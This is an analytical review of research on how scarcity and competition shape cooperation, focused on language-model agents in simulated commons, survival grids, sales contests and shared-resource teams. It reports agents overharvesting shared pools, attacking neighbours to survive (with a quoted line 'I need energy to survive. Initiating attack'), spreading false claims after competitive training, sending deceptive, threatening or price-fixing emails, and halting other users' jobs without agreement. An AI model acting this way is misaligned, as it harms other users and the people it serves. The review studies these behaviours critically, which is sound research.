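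This is a prediction, not an experimental result, but it shows how scarcity could produce parochialism without changing how much agents care about one another. As an agent's own need grows, the partners it gives the least weight are the first to lose its help. The Thai and Guatemalan farmers don't fit this pattern, since they showed no sign of favouring their own group more in the lean months. But their gifts were small, and the recipients were in no immediate danger.

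Competition may be harder to model, because it seems to change the weight itself. In Lanzetta and Englis's experiment, people who expected to compete found the other person's pleasure unpleasant. In Yoshida and Man's formula, that would be a negative weight, so the agent would be better off when its partner went hungry. An agent with a fixed positive weight can't develop this reaction. Christov-Moore and colleagues propose agents that learn whom to count as part of themselves, and these might develop it.

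Researchers could test this by giving the players in Gathering an energy level that falls at each step and a coupling weight towards their rival, then varying how quickly apples grow back. In one version the weight would stay fixed, and in the other it would depend on how well the two players had coordinated. If attacks increased in a shortage only because hungry players put themselves first, they should subside in both versions when the apples came back. If the players with a changeable weight kept attacking, the shortage would have made them care less about each other.

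## Since 2024: language-model agents sharing scarce resources

A language model is a program trained to continue text, most of it written by people. Researchers turn one into an agent by describing a situation to it and carrying out the action it replies with. Unlike the agents that Yoshida and Man trained, a language-model agent has no energy level to maintain. Researchers introduce scarcity through its instructions or the rules of the simulation, and telling the model that it is starving does not reduce its supply of electricity.

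If a language-model agent treats others worse in a shortage, it may be giving their needs less weight, as if its coupling weight had dropped. It may also be imitating how people in stories behave when food runs out. Or it may just be pursuing the goal in its instructions, which harms others only when resources are scarce. Few of the experiments so far can distinguish between these explanations.

### Emptying the lake

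*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions, about a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute, follow the same numerical rules.

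Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each of them 10 tons a month, or 120 over the 12 months of a run. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more. Most of the models did roughly this. Eight of the 13 in the main comparison never kept a resource going for the full year. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, did so in 53% of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47% and GPT-4-turbo with 40%.

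Conversation helped the more successful models, whose overuse rose by about 22% when Piatti and colleagues stopped them from talking. More models improved when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?"

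But the sentence also told the agents the sustainable amount, which many of them couldn't work out. In separate tests, models that had to choose a harvest on their own picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and those that did so more often also made the resource last longer. The collapses therefore seem to result more from bad arithmetic than from a lack of concern. Even an agent that cared only about its own catch had good reason to want more than 20 tons. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some agents only the number and others only the moral point.

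GovSim doesn't show what scarcity does, because every run began with a full lake and no agent needed the fish.

### Newer models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested newer models in a similar game. Four agents drew money from a pool of $120, and whatever they left doubled each round, up to $120. When the agents had equal powers, those based on GPT-5 and o3 kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in each of five runs, and those based on o4-mini did so in two.

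Borah's game is probably easier than GovSim, since GPT-4o also succeeded in all five runs, so this result may not show progress since 2024. Taking $3 from Borah's pool earns a player 1 point but reduces its share of what remains by 0.75 points. In GovSim, a fish left in the lake earns nothing that month, so the temptation to take it is much stronger.

Borah then let one agent move last and take any amount. GPT-5's pool now collapsed in every run, while GPT-4o's always survived. GPT-5 would seem considerate or ruthless depending on which of the two games someone saw.

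The clearest test of scarcity is *Draining the Energy Commons* by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026). Four agents had spare electricity by day but too little at night, when together they needed about 11 kilowatt-hours from a shared reserve on top of their own supplies. The agents were told to keep their own supply going and couldn't communicate. In the main comparison, the researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled.

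The table shows how far, on average, the reserve was below the level at which it refills fastest. The ranges cover three models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Most the reserve can regain per round | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | About 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13% to 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% to 58% |

In the worst shortage, the agents' early requests averaged about 11.1 kilowatt-hours, which was 1.21 times the most the reserve could regain but almost exactly what the agents needed. These requests therefore don't show that shortage made the agents greedy. Requests differed between models, but an agent that always asks for what it needs will preserve the reserve under the conditions in the first row and drain it under those in the last, even if its concern for the others stays the same.

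The agents could have saved the reserve by switching off some of their own demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish agents would do this if they discounted each later round by 5%, but not by 10%. The researchers conclude that the models behaved like impatient optimisers. One could test whether poor planning is the whole problem by telling the agents to protect everybody's supply for the entire run. If they still drained the reserve, selfish instructions couldn't be the reason.

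### Voting to leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a modified GovSim to give the agents something closer to a need. Each agent had to have 7 units of fish per round, from its catch or its savings, or drop out permanently. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs in each condition.

When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, no group did. Letting the agents write and vote on laws raised the success rate to 75% when fish were plentiful, but only to 2.5% when they were scarce. The agents often proposed expelling a member, which could have saved the rest, but then voted against it.

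That might be kindness, but Rehm's follow-up makes it hard to tell. Agents voted on a fixed law that would expel either themselves or another agent, and Rehm varied a short note on the ballot. Without a note, agents accepted their own expulsion 4% of the time when resources were plentiful and 34% in the worst shortage. We would expect the opposite if shortage simply made them care less about the group. In the same shortage, a note about duty to the community raised the figure to 91%, while one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

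Another vote suggests that the agents' reluctance to expel others was also superficial. An expulsion law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they hadn't overlooked it. Rehm concludes that the agents have almost no stable disposition.

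The notes on duty and self-interest were instructions about what to value, so the agents could have changed their behavior because they were obeying or because they were imitating. A better test of imitation would change the story but keep the goal and payoffs the same.

### Attacks in a world without food

Masumori and Ikegami came close to such a test in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Their agents lived on a grid based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. Each agent used 1 unit of energy per step to stay still or 2 to move, and died if it ran out. Agents could collect energy, give it away, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Their instructions included these rules but no direction to survive.

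In a larger world with energy to collect, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, mostly when they shared less. GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce, shared little and didn't attack.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and none anywhere else. They ran these trials with the ordinary instructions, and again with one added sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game.

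| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate over 80%, although the study's summary reports such rates for the strongest models in general. Five of the eight models never attacked. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per cell. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

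The two settings also differ in too many ways to show that scarcity caused the attacks. The larger world had up to 60 agents and ran for 1,000 steps, so an agent there had many more choices than one with no food and only one neighbour beside it.

Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival habits from human writing, and the trials offer some support. The game sentence changed none of the rules, so an agent only calculating how to last longest should have ignored it. The instructions also mentioned killing and dying, and asked the agents for their thoughts and feelings. One attacker told its victim, much as a film character might, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often in the "game", and milder wording than "attack and kill" made little difference in preliminary trials.

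A fuller experiment would describe the same world in two ways, as a struggle for food and as a puzzle in which players move counters. It would also vary whether attacking brings any energy. Agents that are imitating stories should attack less in the puzzle, while agents that are optimising should stop attacking when it brings no energy, under either description. The experiment could also test for concern by letting agents help without losing anything, such as by telling a neighbour about energy they can't reach themselves. If an agent kept quiet only in a shortage, under both descriptions, that would be much better evidence that it cared less, because it would gain nothing by keeping quiet.

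### Winning customers, votes and attention

In the studies above, researchers put already trained models into a shortage or a contest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) instead used competition to train models. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, the model wrote two drafts, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the winning drafts and, in one version of the method, also on the readers' comments.

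The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with comments, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
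| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The models' behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they were instructed to be truthful. For instance, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, an increase of 188.6% and the most striking figure in the paper. Llama's posts became more accurate. Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, as was the average effect of competition on people in the 45-team project.

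In this training, the model's drafts competed only with each other, so there was no competitor to care less about, and the people at risk were the readers. Optimisation is the natural explanation, because training reinforced whatever the readers liked, and they may well like a false claim if they can't check it.

However, after the simpler version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time, which is practically a tie. Yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, so perhaps further training of any kind makes a model more likely to make false claims. El and Zou could test this by training a model on drafts picked at random. If false claims increased just as much, competition wouldn't be the cause.

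*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* by Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examines scarcity and competition together. Agents based on 13 models ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honesty. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. The odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, which would raise a rate of 12% to about 18%.

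Most of these emails contained false statements of fact, which were counted whether or not the agent meant to deceive. An agent that loses track of its business might both run out of stock and get its facts wrong, so the shortage may not have caused the false statements. Li and colleagues describe the link between the two as an association. Emptying randomly chosen machines would show whether shortage itself makes agents less honest.

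### One agent each, or one for everyone

People increasingly send their own agents to deal with other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Users' requests conflicted in all four settings: researchers shared a budget of tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking.

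The results below are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with team members free to message each other.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Value of code included, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

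In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams.

With the token budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so stopping a stranger's unimportant job may be rude and still can help the group.

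Elsewhere the agents did too little. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents trying to take the budget for their own users would probably have acted. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. At the clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95%, above that of the single agent.

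None of these remedies made an agent value other users more, so poor coordination seems to have caused most of the trouble. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) suggests the same. In that study, groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups based on a model called Sol completed 5.12 on average when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. They chose the main option almost equally often either way. The different numbers seem to have helped the agents divide the work without making them ask for less.

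Divided loyalty may still explain part of the gap in *Worse Together*, because the single agent both knew every request and served every user. Researchers could test this by showing each separate agent all the requests from the start while keeping it responsible for one user. Any gap that remained would be harder to blame on missing information. The study also didn't test whether agents treat each other's users worse as resources shrink, which would require comparing tight budgets with generous ones.

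### Who is short of electricity and computing power

Outside simulations, people and companies compete for the computing power that runs these models. In one of the token-budget scenarios, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. If an agent loses that contest, a researcher goes without results, but the model itself loses nothing and will answer the next request as well as before.

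Electricity is similar. The company that runs a data centre buys the power and may compete for it with factories and households. The model doesn't bid for power or pay the bill, so making it more considerate wouldn't settle how much electricity the company should have. That is for the company, other customers and grid regulators to decide.

A model that uses a shared allowance on one person's behalf can affect other users. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of several agents sharing credit for an online AI service. Each agent can serve its own user sensibly and still help use up everyone's credit. If one agent holds back, it may only leave more for the others to take, so the report recommends limits that apply to all of them.

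Computing power is also scarce for the people who study these problems. Running the 74 scenarios in the benchmark from *Worse Together* once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Paliskara and colleagues say that most researchers can't yet afford such experiments.
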